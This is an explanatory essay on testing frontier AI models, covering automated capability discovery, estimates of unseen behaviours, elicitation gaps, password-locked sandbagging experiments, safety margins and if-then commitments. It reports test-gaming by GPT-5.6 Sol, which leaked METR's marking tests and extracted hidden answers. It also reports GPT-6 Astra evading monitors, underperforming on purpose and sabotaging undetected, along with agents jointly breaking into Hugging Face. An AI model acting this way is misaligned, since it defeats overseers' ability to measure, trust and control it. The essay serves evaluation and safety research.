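Once a model exists, its developer can give specialists from different fields some time with it and ask them to report anything that surprises them. This is the simplest kind of open-ended testing. The findings depend heavily on who the specialists are. A chemist might recognise a clever shortcut in a synthesis that a programmer would miss.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends giving a model a few very long tasks, each of which would take a person days or weeks. Ideally the model works with live services and real users. Testers then read its activity log closely instead of calculating a score. Examples include having Claude play a Pokémon game and Anthropic's project to have it write a C compiler, although both took place in a closed test environment. During such long tasks, a model meets obstacles that nobody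 planned, and the log records how it got past them. An agent that passes by evading a restriction gets the same score as one that passes honestly, so only someone reading the log would notice. But a handful of tasks can't show how often an agent would do this.

Researchers can also give agents no task at all. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents without a goal and observed them over an extended period. The agents fell into three recurring patterns of behaviour, which differed measurably between model families. Such tests mainly reveal tendencies, such as how an agent might behave when it has finished its work or its instructions are unclear.

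People are slow and expensive explorers, so some researchers have handed the job to a model. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the scientist, invent tests for another, the subject. They started with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then ran this loop:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of tasks from the archive.
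2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes a program to set and mark them, adjusting the difficulty if the subject finds them too easy.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program files those it consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failures.

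With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents a task. Survey respondents judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic marking, which had an F1 score of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect agreement). The marking was slightly too generous and least reliable on the tasks that people found very difficult. Some results were surprising. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of a famous logic riddle, a version Lu and colleagues couldn't find online, yet it failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

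The results depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested the same GPT-4o, it generated 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including one to design a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Many of these had not come up when GPT-4o tested itself. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should use several scientists, which seems right, though models trained on much the same text probably miss some of the same things.

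Automated discovery is cheap enough for any developer to use, but the experiments are a long way from finding a dangerous ability. Each test was a single text exchange, without tools or other agents. The most worrying discoveries would probably involve very difficult tasks, and the marking was worst on those. The models tested are also old. Newer ones should make better scientists, as Lu and colleagues expected, but their answers are also harder to mark.

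Some later tools automate a narrower job. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Bloom, which generates many test scenarios and measures how often a behaviour specified in advance appears in them. This can save testers a lot of work, but it doesn't add to the list of things to look for.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a check that the company now runs before releasing a model. OpenAI takes past conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. It then audits the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that earlier models didn't show, and measures how often each kind occurs. Because the conversations are real, they contain few clues that would let a model recognise a test and behave differently.

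*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes two remaining problems with the method: simulating enough conversations, and making the audit sensitive enough to notice what is wrong with them. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because the tester may have to rebuild files or websites that have changed since the original conversation.

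Replaying old conversations can also miss new abilities, because people mostly ask a model for things they think it can do. If no earlier model could find flaws in computer hardware, few of the recorded conversations will ask a model to do so, and replaying them is unlikely to reveal that the new model can.

Someone also has to read the results. At two minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take one person more than 300 hours. An AI auditor is faster, but if its instructions list what to look for, it will mostly find those things. One way around this is to have the auditor summarize each transcript in a sentence, group similar summaries, and pass the smallest groups to people. Lu and colleagues' program similarly groups its tasks and reports on the oddest results in each group, but they still found that people were better at choosing the most telling examples.

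Testers could run an archive of discovered tasks during training, on each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison between two different models by giving all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Llama did far worse than GPT-4o on tasks with many steps but came closer in creative writing. If a group of tasks moved from failure to success across successive checkpoints of one model, the developer would have a warning while it could still pause training. Early checkpoints follow instructions badly, though, so testers would have to put worked examples in the prompt. They would also need to search for new tasks periodically, because an old archive can't contain tasks that nobody had thought of when it was made.

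### When a search has gone on long enough

Testers who find no failures can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose they run a model 1,000 times and it never reveals a password. If it reveals one in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At a rate of 0.3%, the model would reveal a password 30,000 times in ten million uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, the testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

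The calculation works for a behaviour that somebody has named. For behaviours that nobody has named, testers can use a method that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The tester estimates the chance that the next run will show something new by dividing the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 14 behaviours appeared only once in 2,000 runs, that chance is about 14/2,000, or 0.7%.

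To see why, imagine that any one of the 2,000 runs had come last. It would have revealed something new only if it was one of the 14 whose behaviour appeared in no other run. That is a chance of 14 in 2,000, or 0.7%, and the next run should have about the same chance. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ten million uses would show a behaviour that the testers never saw.

The estimate is fairly accurate on average. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its bias shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, so the bias is negligible here. Random variation in the number of one-off behaviours matters more. If that number varies like an ordinary random count, 14 is compatible with a true figure from about 0.4% to 1.2%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't need this assumption but is much looser. After n runs, the chance that the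 unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 2,000 runs and a 5% chance, ε is 3.9 percentage points, more than five times the estimate.

A developer can use this estimate to set a stopping rule beforehand, such as continuing until the estimate falls below 0.1%. The estimate can also help the developer choose where to search, which is how *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses it. If the last 2,000 runs by human testers produced 14 behaviours seen only once and the last 2,000 by an automated scientist produced 60, the automated scientist should run the next batch.

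A search can look more complete than it is if the readers sort behaviours too coarsely. Putting every kind of bad code in one category, for example, would leave few one-off behaviours and so lower the estimate of what remains unseen. The estimate also ignores how serious the unseen behaviours are. An estimate of 0.7% would be nothing to worry about if those behaviours were all harmless oddities, but it would be worrying if even one were a new way of attacking a power grid.

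In Lu and colleagues' experiment, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. This isn't a Good-Turing estimate, because the scientist could see part of the archive and its proposals were meant to be new. But 20% is not far below the rate for the whole experiment, about 27%, so the search was far from exhausted when it stopped.

### Estimating how common a rare behaviour will be

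After a search finds a harmful behaviour even once, the developer needs to know how often it will happen among millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question using the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. The paper calls the share of harmful answers the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability rises as users send more prompts.

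They found that it gets worse in a regular way. For the worst prompts, the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold. A developer can measure the proportion in a small test and extend the pattern. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
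|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.4 | 26% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful answer from the worst one. Yet a million prompts would typically include one that produces a harmful answer about a quarter of the time. Even if each prompt had only a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one from half a million prompts would be over 99%.

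To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one. They fitted their line to the ten highest values in a small sample and compared the forecast with what happened in a much larger one. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

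Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for forecasting which instructions from business customers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options, but those were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it has to act.

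Other methods save runs by making the rare event more common and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and give each answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas testers using ordinary sampling would need some 30,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing even one such answer. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which outsiders rarely have.

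Eshra and colleagues developed a method that outsiders can use to search for a model's rare bad behaviour. Testers send the model a batch of prompts, keep those with the worst results, make variations on them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, the prompts left after three rounds represent the worst one in a thousand. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 runs, and they tried the method on ten models with public weights and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured only wasteful behaviour, such as absurdly long answers. They also used a formula to generate the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

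All three methods need a named behaviour and a way to recognise it, so they can't be used until a search has found something.

### When use differs from testing

The calculations in this section, from the password example onwards, assume that each test run is an independent draw from the same mix of requests that the model will get after release. A tester learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand different questions. Poor elicitation can also make a model look safer than it is.

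Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the mix of requests changes. They expected past requests to often represent future ones, but noted that attackers adapt to each model and that people try new things once a model becomes capable of them. Suppose that 1% of real uses involve many agents working together, that one in ten of these uses causes harm, and that no test includes them. Overall, one use in a thousand causes harm, or 10,000 in ten million. Testers could run single agents indefinitely without seeing this harm, and their upper limit on the rate of harm would keep falling towards zero. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working together like this.

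Repeating the same test doesn't help find abilities and harms that nobody has listed. Developers can draw their tests from recent use, try the model with a small group of customers first, and keep recalculating their estimates after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They can also reserve part of the testing budget for situations that are rare now but likely to become more common, such as large groups of agents, and report those results separately so that a good average doesn't hide them.

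### What developers have promised

Few companies have committed to any of this. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on identifying unknown risks, where 10% means its framework barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, suggest that red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) may reveal new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the three describes a process for finding new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% on using red-teaming results to update its threat models, either.

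These scores measure companies' written promises, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it, because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. OpenAI searches for unexpected behaviour by replaying old conversations, regardless of what its framework contains. The scores are also generally low, with an overall median of 18%, partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. They are also out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

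OpenAI scored highest for identifying risks in general, at 32%. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for a few "tracked" categories. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The framework also has "research categories" for dangers that don't yet qualify, such as an AI system copying itself or deliberately doing badly in tests. These categories sensibly let the company list a danger before anyone can measure it, but they still cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

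The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess for their most powerful models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The companies must also look for other large-scale risks that these models might pose, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Code largely leaves each company to judge how much searching is enough.

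California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company can hardly be fined for failing to look for unknown risks if its framework doesn't promise to look for them. Outsiders could check such a promise if it committed the company to reporting how many runs it did before each release, which settings they covered, how many behaviours appeared only once, and what it did about those behaviours. OpenAI's replay method would already allow part of this, because a developer can publish the rates of misbehaviour it expects before a release and later compare them with what users encounter.

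## Allowing for what the tests miss

A test score measures what a model managed with the prompts, tools and computing time that the testers gave it. Someone with a better prompt or more patience might get better results, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what a more determined effort would.

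OpenAI's safety framework allows for this gap by treating the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). The company's testers are supposed to use the model's highest settings, the best available software for running it as an agent, and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Academic papers often don't describe their set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of such papers, points out that without those details, a claim about a model's ability is a claim about one way of testing it.

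### How much a finished model can still improve

Kojima and colleagues' "step by step" prompt improved a model that was already on sale, and there are many other ways to do this without expensive retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much models gain from new tools, better prompts, programs that organise a model's work (known as scaffolds), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for finetuning.

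Because the improvements affect different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted them all into training compute. Suppose a model scores 60% with a new tool, and a developer would need five times the training compute to reach 60% without it. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. The pair outperformed a version with 175 billion weights that answered in the ordinary way. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the checker took about 0.05% as much compute as training the original model, although each answer took some 200 times as much compute to produce.

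Most of the improvements they studied had gains above 5, many above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Epoch AI estimated that compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a gain of 5 is worth roughly one year of growth and a gain of 20 about two. Far more people can afford these improvements than can afford to train a frontier model, so a developer can't assume it will be the one to discover them.

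The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Most of the gains also apply to a narrow range of tasks. A gain can also look enormous because extra training hardly helps on that particular test. For one maths test, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some such results implausible. They also suspected that improvements add less when combined than their separate gains suggest, but had too little data to check.

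### Giving the model more time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has more recent evidence about computing time. Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, including everything it reads, writes and works out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on its computer security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, at an 80% success rate.

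A low token limit distorts results most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. One of its exercises, an attack on a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

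Some of these findings come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits ten to a thousand times higher than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and carried on. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the main experiment, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

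Newer models generally gained more from the higher limits than older ones, so a fixed limit may hide more of the ability of each new generation. AISI found that the horizon for computer security had grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured with the higher limit. A company that keeps its test unchanged to compare successive models may therefore underestimate both the latest model's ability and the rate of progress.

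More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. In the security tests, the models were also told when they had succeeded. That is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen would have no such quick check.

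Testers can keep raising the token limit until the score levels off. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report it as a minimum, along with the limit. For example, AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of at least 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

Testers rarely know how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they have nothing to compare their result with. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding an ability themselves. Their procedure for computer programming was as follows:

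1. Take a model with 7 billion weights that is good at programming.
2. Train it to write good programs when a password appears in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate the poor programs of a much weaker model.
3. Finetune the locked model without using the password, as a tester would who suspected a hidden ability.
4. Compare its performance with what it can do when given the password.

They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in programs. For tasks with long answers, finetuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. With enough good examples, the models came close to their full performance on everything except explaining mistakes.

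Finetuning on one locked subject also often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for testers looking for abilities that nobody has listed, because they may not need examples of the exact ability. But finetuning on a subject that wasn't locked did little to unlock the others.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, the model they were testing often performed far below its true ability, however many examples they added. They point out that this weakens some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company finetuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. If a model can do something better than any person, nobody will be able to write good examples of it.

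Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model produced so few correct solutions that there was almost nothing to reward.

A password is also a simple way to hide a capability, and finetuning may undo it unusually easily. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this is becoming more common.

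These experiments support finetuning as a standard part of testing for dangerous abilities, at least where good examples exist. They don't give developers a number to add to a test score to allow for what the test missed. Failing to unlock an ability is also weak evidence that the model lacks it if the testers had only poor examples, which is likely for an ability nobody anticipated.

### When a model outgrows the test

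A test can also be too easy. If a model solves nearly every task, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had this problem with its time horizons, which are probably the most widely quoted measure of progress in AI agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

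To locate that point accurately, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model often fails, but it has too few of those for the newest models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, which could mean 20 hours or 100. It warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

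GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On METR's usual software for running agents, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

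| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do and gives a result far above the range the tasks can measure. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

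METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It used other test results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. That is probably right, but a trend is poor evidence against a surprise, because it predicts well only if the new model resembles the previous ones. The cheating was also a sign of ability, since finding and exploiting weaknesses in a test environment takes some of the same skills as hacking.

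OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Calculating a safety margin

Suppose a company has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once its time horizon reaches 8 hours, and its latest test gives 3 hours. To decide whether 3 hours is safely below the threshold, it has to allow for the elicitation gap and for any progress before the next test:

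horizon to plan for = measured horizon × elicitation factor × 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time in months)

If ability doubles every 4 months and the next test is 3 months away, the last term is 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. If better elicitation would also double the score, the result is 3 × 2 × 1.68, or about 10 hours. The company should treat the threshold as reached, even though the measured score of 3 hours is less than half of it.

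The answer is sensitive to every input. Each row of this table changes one of them:

| Change | Horizon to plan for | Treat the 8-hour threshold as reached? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 hours | Yes |
| Measured horizon is 2 hours | 6.7 hours | No |
| Better elicitation adds nothing | 5.0 hours | No |
| Better elicitation adds half | 7.6 hours | No |
| Better elicitation multiplies the score by 7 | 35 hours | Yes |
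| Ability doubles every 7 months | 8.1 hours | Yes, barely |
| Tests are 1 month apart | 7.1 hours | No |
| Tests are 6 months apart | 17 hours | Yes |

The elicitation factor is the hardest to estimate. AISI found a factor of 7 when it raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, so a company that tests with a low limit could easily be wrong by that much. A company that has already used a high limit, good tools and finetuning could reasonably choose a smaller factor. The gains that Davidson and colleagues report can't determine which factor to use, because they are expressed in training compute and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into hours of human work.

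Using both the elicitation factor and the doubling time may also count some improvements twice, because part of the growth in measured horizons comes from better prompts and scaffolds, which the elicitation factor already covers. If the company has stopped training the model, the model's ability can grow only through such improvements. The doubling time is more relevant to a company that is still training, or that wants the margin to cover its next model too.

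The gap between tests is easier to control. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are still behind the frontier, calls for a full retest whenever a model has had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The six-month limit is meant to catch improvements made after training. But if ability doubled every 4 months, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months. Monthly testing would reduce this to 1.2, but a company couldn't test much more often than monthly, because METR's own evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks.

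The company can also use the formula in reverse to find the measured score at which it should act, which here is 8 ÷ (2 × 1.68), or about 2.4 hours. METR's template recommends publishing such scores as "early warning thresholds". Acting at a score well below the threshold itself also makes the test's ceiling less of a problem. With the same allowances, a test that is reliable up to 16 hours would be enough for a threshold of about 54 hours.

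The threshold needs some care because a model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours may already be able to do some 8-hour tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over 2 hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Where one success would be enough to cause serious harm, a company can count a task as passed at a success rate well below 50%. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 policy used 10%.

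### How wide the margin should be

The calculation so far uses a single best guess for each input, so its result has about an even chance of being too low. To do better, the company has to state how uncertain it is about each input. Suppose it is 95% confident that the measured horizon is within a factor of 3.5 of the truth (roughly the upward error in METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol). Suppose it is also 95% confident in each of two other ranges, an elicitation factor between 1 and 4 and a doubling time for ability of 3 to 6 months.

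If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that scores 3 hours has about a 62% chance of passing 8 hours before the next test. The upper end of the combined 95% range is about 43 hours. This is lower than the 84 hours given by multiplying the three worst cases together, because all three are unlikely to happen at once.

To limit the chance of passing the threshold unnoticed to 5%, the company would have to act at a score of about 43 minutes instead of 2.4 hours. If scores double every 4 months, it would be acting 7 months earlier, and 14 months before the measured score reached 8 hours.

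Acting on a 5% chance also means that most alarms will seem false. Among models that score exactly 43 minutes, 19 out of 20 would not pass the threshold before the next test. Many of these alarms would be early, since the ability would arrive eventually, but staff and customers who had put up with the restrictions might see little difference between an early alarm and a false one. A series of apparent false alarms could lead people to ignore a correct warning, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly people stop believing warnings about AI.

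A narrow margin does harm only if the company is wrong about what its model can do. The company then has a model with a dangerous ability and without the promised safeguards, and customers may already be using it. Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends on how much worse that would be than a false alarm. Acting on a 5% chance that the model has crossed a threshold makes sense if missing the threshold would be at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is surely far higher for help with making a biological weapon. It may be lower for an ability that mostly produces spam, and a 14-month delay would be hard to justify.

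The harm from a false alarm also depends on how a company responds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can therefore set a wide margin for inexpensive measures, such as closer monitoring, and a narrower one for stopping a release.

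Better testing also shortens the restrictions that caution requires. If the company in the example could cut the error in its measured horizon from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 1.5, it could wait for a score of about 72 minutes and still keep the risk at 5%. That would avoid about three months of restrictions, and the money saved would buy a large number of tokens for testing.

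## Writing down in advance what will trigger which response

A safety margin helps only if somebody acts when a model reaches it. By then the company usually has a nearly finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to release something similar, so it has reasons to decide that the test result isn't as bad as it looks. With an if-then commitment, a company decides how to respond before anyone knows which model it will delay.

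Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no expertise, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's advice. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model, or even keep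 it.

People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still support such a rule, because it requires strong safeguards only if the capability arrives and little more than testing until then. The commitment also gives staff a deadline. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

### One commitment, part by part

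This hypothetical commitment covers the kind of group attack that OpenAI's test agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A hundred copies of the model, working together without human help, can take over a fully updated company network in at least one attempt in 20. |
| Evidence | An outside team makes 60 attempts on a simulated network before staff first use the model, and again every month. It switches off refusals and sets a generous token limit. One success counts as reaching the trigger. |
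| Response | Staff run the model only on machines cut off from the internet. Customers get access only after outside testers have tried for two weeks, and failed, to make a group of copies attack a test network. |
| Deadline | Staff isolate the model within 24 hours of the first success. The safeguards for customers pass their test within four weeks. |
| Decider | The head of security orders the isolation alone. Only the board's safety committee can lift it, with the outside team's written agreement. |
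| If the response isn't ready | The company stops training this model and anything more capable until it is ready, and announces the stop within a week. |

A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has only about a 5% chance of failing all 60, so the test will rarely miss it. The test will also give some early alarms, because a model that succeeds on average only once in 100 attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 60.

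Leaving out any part would let the company keep its word while the danger remained. With a vaguer trigger, such as "dangerous hacking ability", staff would still be arguing about the definition on the day of the release. Without the rules on evidence, the company could test one copy of the model with a low token limit and truthfully report that the model had failed. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was weak on the response. It named dangerous levels of capability and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to match them case by case. A company with such a framework would start discussing what to do only after learning that its model was dangerous.

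Without a deadline, the company could work on its safeguards for a year while people used the model. Under METR's template for companies behind the frontier, development halts if the company hasn't confirmed within four weeks of the start of testing that its security matches the model's abilities. The company also names one person with primary responsibility. Otherwise, the head of security could wait for the chief executive to act while the chief executive waits for the board.

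The rule for what happens when the safeguards aren't ready is the hardest to accept, because it can cost the company a great deal of money. Without it, a company that misses its deadline has to choose between breaking its promise and bearing a loss it never agreed to. The company also needs a practical way to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch.

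### Triggers for a danger nobody can name

The example above copies an attack that had already happened, so almost nobody would have written it before July 2026. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that risks nobody has thought of might matter more than the ones that commitments cover. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve commitments, but it could include only capabilities that someone had already thought of.

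Karnofsky points out, though, that many different threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights. A company that isolates its training machines because it fears one kind of attack gets some protection against others. A trigger therefore doesn't have to specify the danger, as long as the response works against many dangers.

One such trigger is general ability. In METR's template, a company sets a maximum score on each of several ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, all below the best results of early 2024. When a model exceeds any of these limits, the company notifies its chief executive and an outside auditor and begins full testing for dangerous abilities. The company would therefore test more closely whenever a new ability of any kind arrived as part of a broad improvement. The trigger would miss a model that had learned something dangerous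 from biological data but did poorly on general tests, so METR excludes specially trained models from the lighter rules that apply below the limits. It would also miss abilities that appear only when many copies of a model work together, since each copy's score would stay the same. Every new frontier model would exceed the limits, so a company at the frontier would need to keep raising them or use a measure on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

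A company can instead watch how much of its AI research the AI is doing. If AI systems speed up that research enough, new abilities may appear faster than people can examine them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as if each had gained a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. The evidence can be a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations by the time the evidence was complete.

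OpenAI calls the second kind of evidence a lagging indicator, so in practice the company would have to rely on recognising a superhuman researcher. The share of research that AI does is also easy to misjudge. For example, AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't show who decides what to build. This trigger would also miss surprises from ordinary training runs directed by people, such as GPT-2's ability in French.

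Another option is to require that people can still tell what a model is doing. It would then matter less what the new ability was, as long as the model wrote down its reasoning when using it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would have been a hard case for such a rule. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and could sometimes commit sabotage without being caught.

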